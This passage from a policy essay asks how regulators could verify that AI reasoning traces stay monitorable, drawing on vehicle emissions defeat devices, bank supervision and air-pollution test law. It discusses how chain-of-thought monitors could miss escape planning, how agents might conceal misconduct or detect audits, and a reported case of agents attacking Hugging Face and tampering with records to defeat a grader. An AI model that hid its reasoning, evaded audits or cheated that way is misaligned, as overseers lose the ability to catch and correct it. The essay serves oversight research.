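2. If the model reasons about doing this in writing, the monitor will catch it.

This argument doesn't require traces to be faithful in general. A trace can contain irrelevant reasoning, and the model can think silently about harmless things, as long as it can't do the dangerous task silently.

To test the first premise, a developer can run its usual tests of dangerous capabilities while preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. Testers will overestimate what the model can do silently if it does its working in the answer instead. They may underestimate it if the model fails on purpose, or if they don't let it produce filler text, since even meaningless filler can give a model room for extra computation. Underestimates are more dangerous because they make the safety case look stronger than it is.

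Latent reasoning would break the first premise, and ordinary progress can break it too. Suppose a skilled person would need 40 minutes to plan the escape, and the developer shows that its model can handle only four-minute tasks without a reasoning trace. A tenfold increase, roughly what UK AISI's tests suggested for Astra, would eliminate that margin. The traces might be as readable as before, and the monitor might still catch every plan that appeared in them, so a developer that tested only its monitor would miss the failure.

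The second premise fails when the model does write out its reasoning but the monitor can't recognise it. The text may have drifted into a private shorthand, or its wording may carry a hidden meaning. Astra's greater control over its traces is a reason to test this premise again.

Even a sound case of this kind covers only harms that require written reasoning. As Schulz points out, the developer needs a separate argument for any way the agent could cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. The developer might show, for example, that the agent has no access to the system it would have to damage.

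### Five indicators of monitorability

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), Davies and Bearman propose a standard set of evidence for developers to publish. They treat trace monitoring as a chain of five conditions and choose an indicator for each. They also audit what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose, and give all three the same marks.

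| Condition | What the developer would disclose | Audit result for each company |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks | Raw traces and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| People can read the trace | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| The trace reflects the model's actual computation | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test | Partial |
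| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that evades it | Partial |
| The trace improves on watching actions alone | The monitor's results with actions, with traces and with everything | Full |

The July version of the paper counted four indicators and listed access to traces separately. After Astra's release, Davies and Bearman added architecture to the access requirement, because a model may keep writing traces while depending on them less. Access comes first in the chain partly because outsiders can't reproduce the other scores without the traces.

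Faithfulness needs several tests because it can fail in several ways. Planted cues, like those OpenAI used on Astra, can expose a model that settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. Altering the trace can show whether the model relies on what the text says or does the real computation elsewhere. If performance drops when testers reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning, the exact wording was probably carrying information that a reader couldn't see.

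The last indicator, which Davies and Bearman call uplift, is easy to misread. Suppose a monitor catches 70% of misconduct from actions alone and 90% when it can also read traces, an uplift of 20 points. A year later, the uplift is five points. If the figures are now 85% and 90%, action monitoring has improved and nothing is wrong. If they are 70% and 75%, the traces have lost most of their value. Developers therefore need to publish both figures as well as the difference between them.

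Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set is feasible because each indicator has been reported by at least one company. Their marks support a weaker conclusion, since no company has yet made a full disclosure for four of the five indicators. A partial mark typically means that the company tested only one domain or method, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave only a summary. The companies also define and measure the indicators differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

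The proposal doesn't entirely fix this. It lets developers choose the test, partly so that they can adopt better methods and partly to make gaming harder. Using several indicators also makes it harder to game just one, since excellent faithfulness scores would look odd beside a monitor that misses a lot. But developers could still choose easy tests. Davies and Bearman want a shared set of threats for the detection tests, and the other indicators would benefit from something similar.

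The indicators also don't measure whether the monitor is running on everything it should. Davies and Bearman put this outside their paper's scope, though they note that red-teaming exercises have found such gaps. OpenAI's monitor could have scored well on all five indicators in July and still have been off when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Disclosure could also help developers keep an agreement like the one in the two-firm example, because each could check on the other. Published indicators would make a decline in monitorability embarrassing, though Astra suggests that embarrassment may not be enough. OpenAI reported the decline, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway.

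### Reports that outsiders can check

Redwood Research published its reporting proposal a week after Astra's release. Under the proposal, companies would work with outside evaluators to report regularly on how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, using opaque serial depth or another suitable measure. Companies would also share their evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, with trade secrets removed.

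The reports would cover any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes that the company never intends to sell. Outsiders could then learn about a troubling design early, which partly answers the objection that tests come too late. Redwood also wants to know roughly how much research computing power and how many researchers each company devotes to such designs.

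The most useful part of the proposal may be the published policy. Each company would state which architectures it thinks could damage monitorability, what evidence would convince it that a particular architecture doesn't, and how it will trade monitorability against performance. A company would find it harder to accept weak evidence for a new model if it had already published a stricter standard.

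The Frontier Model Forum asks for less. It recommends that developers create and publish tests of monitorability, report the results in model cards "as appropriate", and use the scores when choosing algorithms, data and architectures. For example, a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its traces much harder to read. The Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. That's reasonable, since nobody knows yet how much monitorability is worth, but a company could follow the recommendations and still give up readable traces. A process-based rule could keep this flexibility and require the company to record its reasons each time it overrides a recommendation.

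The Forum declines to recommend publishing raw traces, because developers might then feel pressure to clean them up for the public. Davies and Bearman would limit access to qualified third parties for other reasons, including that competitors could train their own models on published traces. Several developers have already given METR the raw traces of internal models for a pilot risk assessment. Architecture is more sensitive, and Anthropic has said that sharing details of it carries a high risk of leaks.

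### The UN rules for automated driving

Regulators of self-driving cars have gone furthest with this approach. They can't list every situation a car will meet, and they don't want to dictate how its software works. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft UN rules require no particular technology and set no numerical performance standard. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case that their system is free from unreasonable risk in the conditions they built it for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather.

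Three kinds of evidence support that safety case. Auditors examine how the company manages safety, both during development and after the cars are on the road. The company tests the system in simulation, on a track and in real traffic, and has to show that its simulations are credible. Once the cars are in use, the company must monitor them, investigate dangerous events and report them to the authorities.

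Audits, track tests and reports from the road can make up for one another's gaps. Suppose a simulator makes cyclists too easy to see at dusk. An auditor might notice that nobody had compared the simulator with real footage, or a track test might expose the error. If both missed it, reports of near misses could still reveal it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a session report in which Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, safety cases and reports from the road than on strict pass/fail tests.

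Governments approved the rules on June 24, 2026, but the rules were not yet in force in early December. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), governments voted twice on identical rules because two international agreements govern vehicle standards. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. Under a legal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30, the agreement's members have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members, meaning at least 13 of the 62, object.

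Under the 1998 agreement, by contrast, which includes the United States and China, a member that votes for a rule is expected to start the process of adopting it at home. It can decline if it gives its reasons, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US car safety regulator. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. China has written a mandatory standard that covers the core of the UN rules and, as Beijing Daily (2026) reported, adds uniform test scenarios. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027.

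The UN rules are a serious precedent for designing a process-based rule, but there is no record yet of how well they work. AI regulators would also have a harder time with the third kind of evidence. When a self-driving car hits a cyclist, people can usually see that something went wrong without knowing how its software reasoned. A flaw that an AI agent plants in a program may look like an ordinary mistake or never be found.

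### Northern Rock and the people who read the files

All these proposals need reviewers who understand the evidence and have time to question it. The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) lacked such reviewers when it supervised Northern Rock, a fast-growing bank that relied heavily on wholesale markets for its funding, and in September 2007 the Bank of England had to rescue the bank with emergency lending. The FSA described its approach as outcomes-focused, but it left the main responsibility for a bank's soundness with the bank's managers and relied on supervisors to challenge them. A process-based AI rule would divide the work in much the same way.

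About eighteen months before the rescue, an FSA panel put Northern Rock under its lightest regime and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). Standard practice didn't require supervisors to give the panel any serious financial analysis, so they gave it none. The FSA's internal auditors thought such analysis might have drawn attention to the bank's ambitious growth targets, thin margins and dependence on wholesale funding.

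Moore (2008) reported in *The blame game*, drawing on the auditors' review, that supervisors held eight meetings with the bank between January 2005 and August 2007. There were none in 2005 and one in 2006. Of the other seven, five took place on a single day and two were by telephone. Three people had headed the responsible department in two and a half years, and the Birmingham Post reported that none of them had met the bank in that time.

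The review found more fault with how supervisors had applied the system than with the system itself. In its announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, the FSA described Northern Rock as an extreme case and promised more supervisors, with a minimum number for each major firm. It also cautioned that better supervision might not have saved the bank. But in its later report on the Royal Bank of Scotland, the FSA found flaws in its general approach to supervising banks, which makes Northern Rock look less like an extreme case.

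An AI regulator could run short of reviewers even faster. Suppose six developers each submit a new safety case every two months, making 36 a year, and checking each one properly takes 500 hours. That is 18,000 hours of work a year, enough for about 11 full-time reviewers. A regulator with four reviewers could spend only about 180 hours on each case.

### Paper compliance and the reply

Paper compliance means producing the required documents without doing the work they are supposed to represent. It can happen without anyone lying. A reviewer with too little time checks only that every required section is there. Developers learn which passages attract questions and reuse the ones that don't. Writing the safety case becomes a job for compliance staff, while the engineers who run the monitor change it several times a year. Eventually the safety case describes a monitor that no longer exists and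 cites tests on a model the company has replaced.

In comments to the US regulator on the UN driving rules, Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned that without meaningful independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its car was safe enough. It also objected that the standard of a "competent and careful human driver" is too vague unless the regulator says how to measure it. In 2026, governments were still drafting guidance on how to interpret the rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

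Supporters of process-based rules can reply that independent verification makes it much harder to comply only on paper. If a monitor no longer works, an evaluator who runs it on fresh tasks will get a poor result, however good the developer's file looks. Redwood's proposal lets outsiders run their own experiments for this purpose. Verification still takes skilled people, but the regulator doesn't have to employ them all, and a few unannounced experiments may reveal more than reading every file in full.

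Developers can also make the reviewer's job easier by stating what would prove them wrong. In the self-copying case, a developer could declare that its first premise fails if outside testers find that the model can complete any 15-minute task without a trace, and that its second fails if the monitor misses more than 2% of attempts to plan an escape. A reviewer with 180 hours can check both results and still have time to judge the quality of the tests. The EU Code's Model Report already has a place for such conditions. If a developer had filed them and then reported a decline that met one of these conditions, it could release the model only by openly changing its own standard.

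Since developers would write these conditions themselves, they could set them so loosely that no model would ever fail. The regulator could discourage this by publishing every developer's conditions side by side. If one company promised to act only when its monitor missed half of all escape plans, while its competitors promised to act at 2%, it would then have to explain the difference.

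## Can outcomes be tested without being gamed? Evidence from vehicle emissions

A developer's promise that its monitor will miss no more than 2% of escape plans means little until somebody decides which plans to test and how hard the agent will try to hide them. Every outcome-based rule needs a test like this, so it can depend on a single observable just as a prescriptive rule can. Supporters of outcome-based rules think regulators can keep the test close enough to real conditions, while supporters of limits on architecture expect developers to get good at passing it. Supporters of justification and disclosure would make each developer explain how its system behaves when nobody is testing it.

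Regulators of vehicle exhaust have dealt with this problem for decades. They have an advantage over AI regulators because anyone with the right equipment can measure what comes out of an exhaust pipe.

### Why the law favours fixed tests

In 1966 the US Congress required vehicle safety standards to be "stated in objective terms". The government's safety agency later wrote a standard requiring carmakers to protect people in a crash without relying on them to fasten a seat belt. The standard limited the forces on a test dummy when a car hit a barrier at 30 miles per hour. Carmakers could choose how to meet the standard, although they argued that only an air bag could do so.

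Several carmakers sued. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the agency could make them develop new technology, but it struck down the clause describing the dummy. The specification allowed the dummy's neck to be anything from very stiff to very flexible, so two compliant dummies could give different readings in identical crashes. The court said an objective test had to give identical results under identical conditions, and compliance had to depend on instrument readings instead of people's opinions. The agency had offered not to penalise a carmaker if officials found that differences between dummies explained a bad result, but the court called this "illusory" because it depended on the officials' judgement. The court delayed the requirement until the agency had written a better specification. In 1973, as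 Rhule recounts, the agency created a new part of its regulations for dummies.

The court was concerned with fairness, because a carmaker faced large penalties for failing and needed to know that the government's test would give the same result as its own. But a firm that can reproduce a test exactly can also design a product around it. Although the ruling interpreted a safety statute and didn't govern emissions tests, any regulator that fines firms for failing a test can expect them to demand one they can repeat.

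Judge Miller, who dissented on this point, thought the law required only the safety standard itself to be objective, by which he meant measurable. On his reading, the agency could set the injury limits immediately and improve the dummy later with the industry's help, as long as it gave carmakers the final specification in reasonable time. Legislators could similarly fix the acceptable miss rate for AI monitoring in law and let the test change.

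### Engines that passed in the laboratory

In a laboratory emissions test, a vehicle or engine runs through a published cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds and loads, while instruments measure its exhaust. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested heavy truck engines with a 20-minute cycle that imitated stop-and-go city driving, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. But many trucks spend most of their time at steady highway speeds.

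In October 1998, seven companies that made 95% of heavy-duty diesel engines for the US market settled charges that their software kept emissions within the limits during the test cycle but weakened the controls on the highway. According to the Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), the companies had sold an estimated 1.3 million such engines. On the highway, the engines emitted up to three times the limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and acid rain. The excess in 1998 alone was more than 1.3 million tons, or 6% of that year's NOx from cars, trucks and industry. The companies agreed to spend more than $1 billion, including an $83.4 million penalty.

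The companies denied breaking the law. They argued, according to Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*, that the EPA had known about their engine controls for years and had approved the test procedures. Margo Oge, who ran the EPA office responsible for vehicles, replied that no company had told the agency about the software. She said the EPA found out in 1997, when it put a failed engine through tougher tests than usual and began measuring trucks on the road. Because the companies settled, no court decided who was right. Their complaint is still a serious objection to punishing firms for results outside the official test, since a firm can say that nobody told it which conditions would count.

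As part of the work that resulted from the settlements, West Virginia University (2002) developed a mobile system for measuring exhaust, along with routes and procedures for testing trucks on the road. In 2013, researchers at the same university used portable equipment to test three diesel cars.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the study to show European legislators that diesel cars could achieve low NOx emissions, not to find fraud, according to a timeline from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). All three cars had been approved under a US limit of about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and another 5 to 20 times. On the laboratory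 cycle, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre. The third car met the limit on most roads but emitted about ten times the limit on a hilly route.

Three cars are too few to show how common a problem is, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the cars they had tested. A bad road result doesn't prove cheating either. ICCT notes that equipment failure, poor maintenance and badly designed tests can explain why vehicles pollute more on the road than in the laboratory. But the gap for two of these cars was very large, and their diagnostic systems indicated no fault. Both had Volkswagen engines, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

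In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to regulators that its cars contained a defeat device, a control that weakens the emission system in normal driving. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how it worked. Volkswagen's engineers began designing the engine in 2006 and realised that they couldn't meet the new US limit and still make a car that enough people would buy. They wrote software that recognised the published test cycles and ran the full emission controls only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. In 2014 the engineers improved the software by adding a check of the steering wheel's angle, which barely changes when a car is on laboratory rollers.

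For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees told regulators that innocent technical problems explained the road measurements. The company had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. Volkswagen (2015) put the number of affected vehicles worldwide at about 11 million. One of its US settlements requires it to test its vehicles on the road with the same type of portable equipment that exposed the fraud.

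### A ban that applied outside the test

The laboratory test failed because it was predictable. The legal ban on defeat devices held up much better because it applied to how a vehicle behaves in ordinary use. For heavy vehicles, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2026) describes a defeat device roughly as a control that makes the emission system less effective in conditions people can reasonably expect in normal driving. This definition covers methods nobody had thought of when officials wrote it, because it doesn't mention steering wheels or any particular kind of software. A similar ban for cars, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2013), was in force while Volkswagen was selling its diesels, so the cars were illegal even though they had passed the official test.

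Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2026), the EPA can also test a heavy vehicle in any conditions likely to occur in normal use. When the EPA investigates a design, the burden is on the manufacturer to show that it contains no forbidden strategy and to explain its software in detail. The ban therefore combines an outcome-based rule with a duty to justify and disclose.

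The ban has exceptions, for example if a control protects the vehicle from damage or if the official test already "substantially" includes the conditions in which the control operates. Officials have to judge what is substantial and what a driver can reasonably expect, so the ban is less objective than the Sixth Circuit wanted safety standards to be. This vagueness makes the ban harder to design around but leaves firms less certain about what they may do.

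The EPA could enforce the ban on defeat devices only after it had measurements from outside the official test. Volkswagen sold cars with the devices from the 2009 model year until 2015 and gave regulators false explanations. A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the agency announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its own checks, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

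### Testing on the road and in use

Most of the affected cars were in Europe. Volkswagen said 8 million were in the EU (Reuters, *Volkswagen says eight million cars in EU affected by cheat software*, 2015). Before the scandal, a European Commission working group was already preparing a road test (ICCT, 2014), which the EU introduced in 2017. Testers drive a car on public roads with portable equipment attached to its exhaust. The rules set ranges for conditions such as temperature and altitude but no exact sequence of speeds, so the car's software has no fixed pattern to recognise.

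Under these rules, a car's emissions on the road must not exceed the laboratory limit multiplied by a conformity factor. The factor was above one because portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory, and at first also because carmakers needed time to adapt. For NOx it started at 2.1, so diesel cars, which had a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, could emit up to 168 milligrams on the road. The EU later cut the factor to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams. Even the initial road limit of 168 milligrams would have exposed a large fraud. One of the Volkswagens in the American study averaged 260 milligrams on a long highway drive, more than three times the European laboratory limit.

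Suspicious results were common before the change. ICCT reviewed 1,400 tests that government authorities had run on European diesel cars under controlled conditions, and compared the results with what it would expect from the engines. NOx was suspiciously high in 85% of the tests on Euro 5 cars and 77% of those on early Euro 6 cars (successive EU emission standards). Diesel cars approved under the road test generally emit much less NOx on the road than the models they replaced. The new test probably explains much of the drop, but carmakers were also facing prosecutions and closer scrutiny, and exhaust technology was improving. A carmaker could still design an engine to run clean within the test's permitted conditions and dirty outside them, for example on very cold days.

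The newest European standard, Euro 7, adds continuous monitoring. Rules the European Commission adopted in 2025 require manufacturers to build in a system that monitors emissions for as long as the vehicle is in use and warns the driver when they are too high. A UN regulation adopted in March 2026 also requires the system to send this information outside the vehicle and includes provisions against manipulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If monitoring is always on, software can't evade it by lowering emissions only during tests. But the manufacturer installs and programs the monitor, so someone else has to check its readings against an independent instrument, such as the particle counters now used in some vehicle inspections.

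### When rare audits deter an AI agent

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models a similar problem for AI agents. The agent understands how its provider will audit and score it, and chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it takes the unauthorised action, it also chooses how much to conceal, for instance by rewriting its command history. The provider commits to random audits and uses training to set the penalty for misconduct.

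More auditing deters some misconduct, but it also gives agents that still misbehave more reason to hide it, so the provider may catch fewer of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gains 30 from misconduct and loses 50 if an audit detects it. Hiding the misconduct takes effort equivalent to a loss of 6 and cuts an audit's chance of detecting it from 100% to 20%. If the provider audits 10% of tasks, the agent loses 5 on average by misbehaving openly and 7 by hiding (6 for the effort and 1 for the remaining risk). It therefore doesn't hide, and the provider catches it 10% of the time. If the provider audits 20% of tasks, the agent loses 10 on average by misbehaving openly and 8 by hiding, so it hides, and the provider catches it only 4% of the time.

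To deter the agent completely, the provider has to make every way of misbehaving unprofitable, including the best-hidden one. The smallest share of tasks it can audit is:

audit share = (1 / penalty) × the largest value of [(gain − cost of hiding) / chance that an audit finds the evidence]

In the example, the largest value is (30 − 6) / 0.2, or 120. With a penalty of 50, the provider would have to audit 240% of tasks, which is impossible. A penalty of 12,000 would reduce the required share to 1%.

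Gans and Holden find that rare audits deter every type of agent if three conditions hold:

- The evidence survives concealment. If hiding in the example reduced the chance of detection to zero, no penalty would be large enough.
- The agent can't learn in advance whether an audit is coming. If it could find out at a cost of 3, it would misbehave only when it was safe, and the provider would have to audit at least 90% of tasks, whatever the penalty.
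- The provider can make the penalty larger than the loss of the task's reward.

Keeping audits secret is already difficult. In the systems that *Blindfold* (2026) measured, agents could find out, without giving anything up, whether they faced an audit.

Gans and Holden use their model to explain the July attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents already had the answers but expected a check on how they had obtained them, so they kept attacking other systems and looked for ways to defeat the check. OpenAI's grader did not check this. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, but the worst penalty they expected was disqualification, which meant they could lose only the credit for the task. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved most of the tasks the agents discussed, and the agents would earn nothing by stopping, so they had nothing to lose by cheating.

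Giving agents some credit for stopping would reduce this incentive. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), which models how agents learn from penalties, also suggests this. In its example, a penalty leads agents to work honestly on tasks they can solve and cheat secretly on tasks they can't, unless they earn a high enough reward for reporting that a task is impossible.

These results are about mathematical models. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change which actions a real agent prefers. A severe penalty in training could also teach the agent to hide its misconduct better, the same danger as in rewarding models for clean-looking traces. A provider that uses such penalties should base them on evidence the agent can't alter, such as logs on a separate computer.

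### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Cars with the same software respond in much the same way to the same conditions, so road tests of a few cars could expose a fault in hundreds of thousands. Cars don't adapt to inspectors by themselves, and Volkswagen's engineers took years to make the changes. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulated firm that redesigns its product to avoid detection, which is close to what Volkswagen did with the steering wheel. An AI agent, however, can change its own behaviour in the middle of a task, as the agents in July did when they tried to disguise their records.

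The cheating at Volkswagen was also deliberate, and some of the people dealing with regulators knew about it. An AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently under test. A duty to disclose can't reveal what the developer doesn't know, though the threat of a fine may push the developer to search harder.

Vehicle and AI testing differ even more in what they can measure. Portable equipment can measure NOx in the exhaust whatever the engine's software does, so it works even when a manufacturer tries to hide emissions. AI overseers have no comparable instrument for detecting sabotage. A regulator can make AI tests as unpredictable as a drive on public roads, but it must still judge the results from traces that leave things out, or from actions that a capable agent has made look innocent.

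Hubinger's proposed test avoids part of this difficulty because the testers know what the monitor should find. The nearest equivalent of a defeat device would be an agent that deliberately hides its sabotage badly during the test, making the monitor look better than it is.

### Announced and unannounced tests

A test can be fair without being predictable. A regulator could publish the miss rate it will accept, the kinds of sabotage it will test and how it will score the results, then choose the tasks at random and keep a full record of each. A developer that failed could rerun those tasks and check the scoring. The developer would get much of the fairness the Sixth Circuit demanded without knowing the tasks in advance.

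Comparing unannounced tests with announced ones would help settle the dispute over outcome-based rules. Suppose a monitor misses 20 out of 1,000 sabotage attempts in an announced test. The regulator then plants 1,000 similar attempts in the company's ordinary work without warning the staff who run the monitor, and the monitor misses 60. The miss rate in daily use is three times the official rate, perhaps because the company used a more sensitive monitor for the announced test. Both tests need many attempts, because with only 50 in each, the same rates would produce one miss and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

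If the gap stayed small across several developers and model generations, that would favor outcome-based rules. If it kept returning after regulators changed their tests, that would favor limits on architecture, provided that models built within those limits had smaller gaps. If developers' own reports revealed the gap before the regulator found it, that would be good evidence for disclosure.

Planted sabotage can't show how an agent behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, because the testers have told it to misbehave. To find out, researchers could give agents tempting opportunities without telling them to misbehave, some in obvious tests and others in tasks that the agents can't distinguish from real work. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* argues that this uncertainty could lead misaligned agents to reveal themselves and discourage them from misbehaving. Such testing need not involve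 many tasks. In the example in *Fixed or just hidden?*, an independent audit of 48 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting concealed cheating at one assumed rate, and an audit of 175 tasks has the same chance at half that rate. A regulator could run audits of that size, but its auditors would need a way to recognise cheating without relying on the agent's own account.

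## Can a rule change its instrument? Evidence from air pollution law

An auditor who needs to recognise cheating without relying on the agent's own account will eventually need a new instrument, but the rule in force may name an old one. Critics of prescriptive rules expect a rule that names a technique to fail when that technique stops working.

Air pollution law is a good test of whether a rule can change its instrument, because it specifies many instruments, some decades old. Regulators have replaced several without rewriting the law from scratch, though this usually took years.

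### Smoke that only an observer could prove

American air pollution standards used to specify a limit and the test for proving that a factory had exceeded it. In *Clean Air Implementation Project v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the number of these reference tests at about 130. The test for smoke was Method 9, in which a trained observer stands with the sun at a certain angle and judges how much of the view the plume blocks.

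Many plants also had a continuous monitor, which shines a beam of light across the chimney and records how much of the light is lost. The EPA trusted these monitors enough to use them when it certified the human observers. But in 1984 a federal court in California held, in a case against Kaiser Steel, that the agency could prove smoke violations only for days when somebody had carried out Method 9. *Test Methods Matter*, by Howard, Guerrero and Ohta, describes the gap this left. Many factories had to run a reference test only once a year, or even once in five years, and they usually scheduled the tests themselves, so they could tune their equipment first.

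The EPA proposed a remedy in 1993 and issued it in February 1997 as the Credible Evidence rule. The rule lets regulators and citizens prove a violation with any credible evidence, and firms can use the same kinds of evidence to defend themselves. The EPA's *Clean Air Act Credible Evidence Rule Finalized* (1997) gives continuous monitoring data, engineering analyses and witness testimony as examples.

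New evidence counts only if it bears on whether the factory would have passed the reference test, had somebody run it. The Justice Department's Supreme Court brief in *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (1999) explained that a substitute must reliably measure the pollutant in the same concentration or mass, over the same period. The rule therefore changed the instrument but kept the quantity it had to measure.

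### The objection that a better test is a stricter limit

Industry fought the rule hard. The EPA received more than 800 comments on a one-page proposal, and opponents filed 96 petitions against the final version. They argued that a limit can't be separated from the test used to set it. The agency had set its limits by running the reference tests at well-equipped plants and checking that those plants could consistently pass. A more sensitive test might find violations that the old one didn't, and a continuous one would catch every brief fluctuation that occasional tests had missed.

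Suppose a plant runs for 8,000 hours a year and the law limits its average smoke over each six-minute period. If the plant exceeds the limit in 1% of those 80,000 periods, it has 800 violations a year. An observer who watches for ten hours sees 100 periods and can expect to find one violation. A continuous monitor records all 800, which puts the plant in a very different legal position even though its smoke is the same.

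The EPA replied that the limits had not changed. It compared the new evidence to radar guns, which make police more likely to catch speeding drivers without changing the speed limit. In 1998 the D.C. Circuit declined to choose between these views because the judges thought the answer might differ from one standard to another. They dismissed the challenge as premature and left firms free to raise the objection when somebody tried to use the new evidence against them.

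In *Sierra Club v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (Eleventh Circuit, 2005), the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, conceded that its own monitors at an Alabama coal plant had recorded smoke above the limit 8,933 times in five years. A former state official estimated that Method 9 covered less than 0.5% of a typical plant's operating hours. Alabama had been excusing excess smoke for up to 2% of operating hours each quarter, and TVA defended this as a fair way to offset the better monitoring. The court called that "a brassy argument". It found no sign that regulators had set the limit expecting plants to exceed it without being caught, and it struck down the practice because the EPA had never approved it.

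But TVA also won part of the case. Until May 20, 1999, when Alabama adopted its own credible evidence rule, the state's regulations specified that Method 9 "shall" determine compliance. The court held that the monitoring data could not be used to prove violations before that date, even though nobody disputed its accuracy. Alabama's wording therefore excluded nearly two years of recorded violations. As a federal body, TVA was also immune from civil penalties.

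In a later case, the objection about changing the test succeeded. American law regulates the removal of material that contains more than 1% asbestos. The official test averages the layers of a material, while a method that the EPA published in 1993 reports each layer separately. Take a pipe coating with three equal layers, one containing 2.4% asbestos and the others none. The average is 0.8%, so the law doesn't cover the coating, but under the 1993 method the layer with asbestos exceeds the threshold. In prosecuting San Diego Gas & Electric, the government used results obtained without following the official test and argued that the Credible Evidence rule allowed this. The courts disagreed, partly because the EPA had never put the 1993 method through formal rulemaking. Howard and colleagues, who defended the company, present the case as proof that test methods matter. They had an interest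 in saying so, but the pipe example shows that the choice of method can determine whether the law applies.

These cases suggest that a regulator who changes what is measured should have to reopen the limit as well as the test, because the change can create new violations. Measuring the same thing more often doesn't raise this problem, since it exposes violations that already existed.

An AI rule could borrow the idea of credible evidence, but it should not copy the wording. If the test were what a trace monitor would have found, a developer whose agent left its sabotage out of the trace could truthfully say that the monitor would have found nothing. The evidence should bear on whether the agent attempted sabotage. Server logs, activation probes and the damaged software could then all count, whatever the trace contained.

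### How a substitute for the filter gets approved

Under the Credible Evidence rule, courts judge substitutes one case at a time. For air quality monitors, the EPA decides in advance using an equivalence test, a procedure for deciding whether a new measuring method may replace the one named in a rule. The agency has had such procedures since 1975 and set out the ones for fine particles in *Revised Requirements for Designation of Reference and Equivalent Methods for PM2.5* (1997).

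Fine particles, or PM2.5, are up to about 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. The reference method draws air through a filter, typically for 24 hours, and a technician then weighs what the filter has caught. The current rules, in the eCFR's *Ambient Air Monitoring Reference and Equivalent Methods* (2026), define PM2.5 partly by this method, so the filter's result is official even where scientists might dispute it. States want alternatives because filters are slow and need a lot of handling.

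A manufacturer that wants approval goes through these steps:

1. It identifies the new method and the class it belongs to. Class I samplers are almost the same as the reference sampler. Class II samplers also weigh a filter but depart substantially from the reference design. Class III instruments measure continuously and give a reading at least every hour.
2. It tests the instrument's basic performance. The further the design departs from the reference, the more tests the EPA can demand, and the agency can invent special ones for an unusual design.
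3. For Classes II and III, it runs the instrument next to reference samplers at several sites, in set seasons. CustomsMobile, which reproduces the regulations, lists three reference samplers per site and at least 23 usable sets of measurements for each season.
4. It compares the two sets of readings. It fits a straight line to them, and for most fine-particle instruments the slope must be between 0.90 and 1.10. The readings must also rise and fall together, with a correlation of at least 0.93 to 0.95, depending on how much the pollution varied, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2008).
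5. It sends the EPA the data, the design and an operating manual. If the agency is satisfied, it designates the instrument a federal equivalent method and publishes a notice.

The fitted line is:

new instrument's reading = intercept + slope × reference reading

When pollution is close to a legal limit, even an instrument that passes can change whether a place appears to comply. The annual limit for fine particles is 9.0 micrograms per cubic metre, which the D.C. Circuit upheld in June 2026 (Dix, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Annual PM2.5 NAAQS Revision to 9.0 µg/m³*). If a town's true average is 8.5, an instrument with an intercept of zero and a slope of 1.10 would report 9.35, and the town would appear to exceed the limit.

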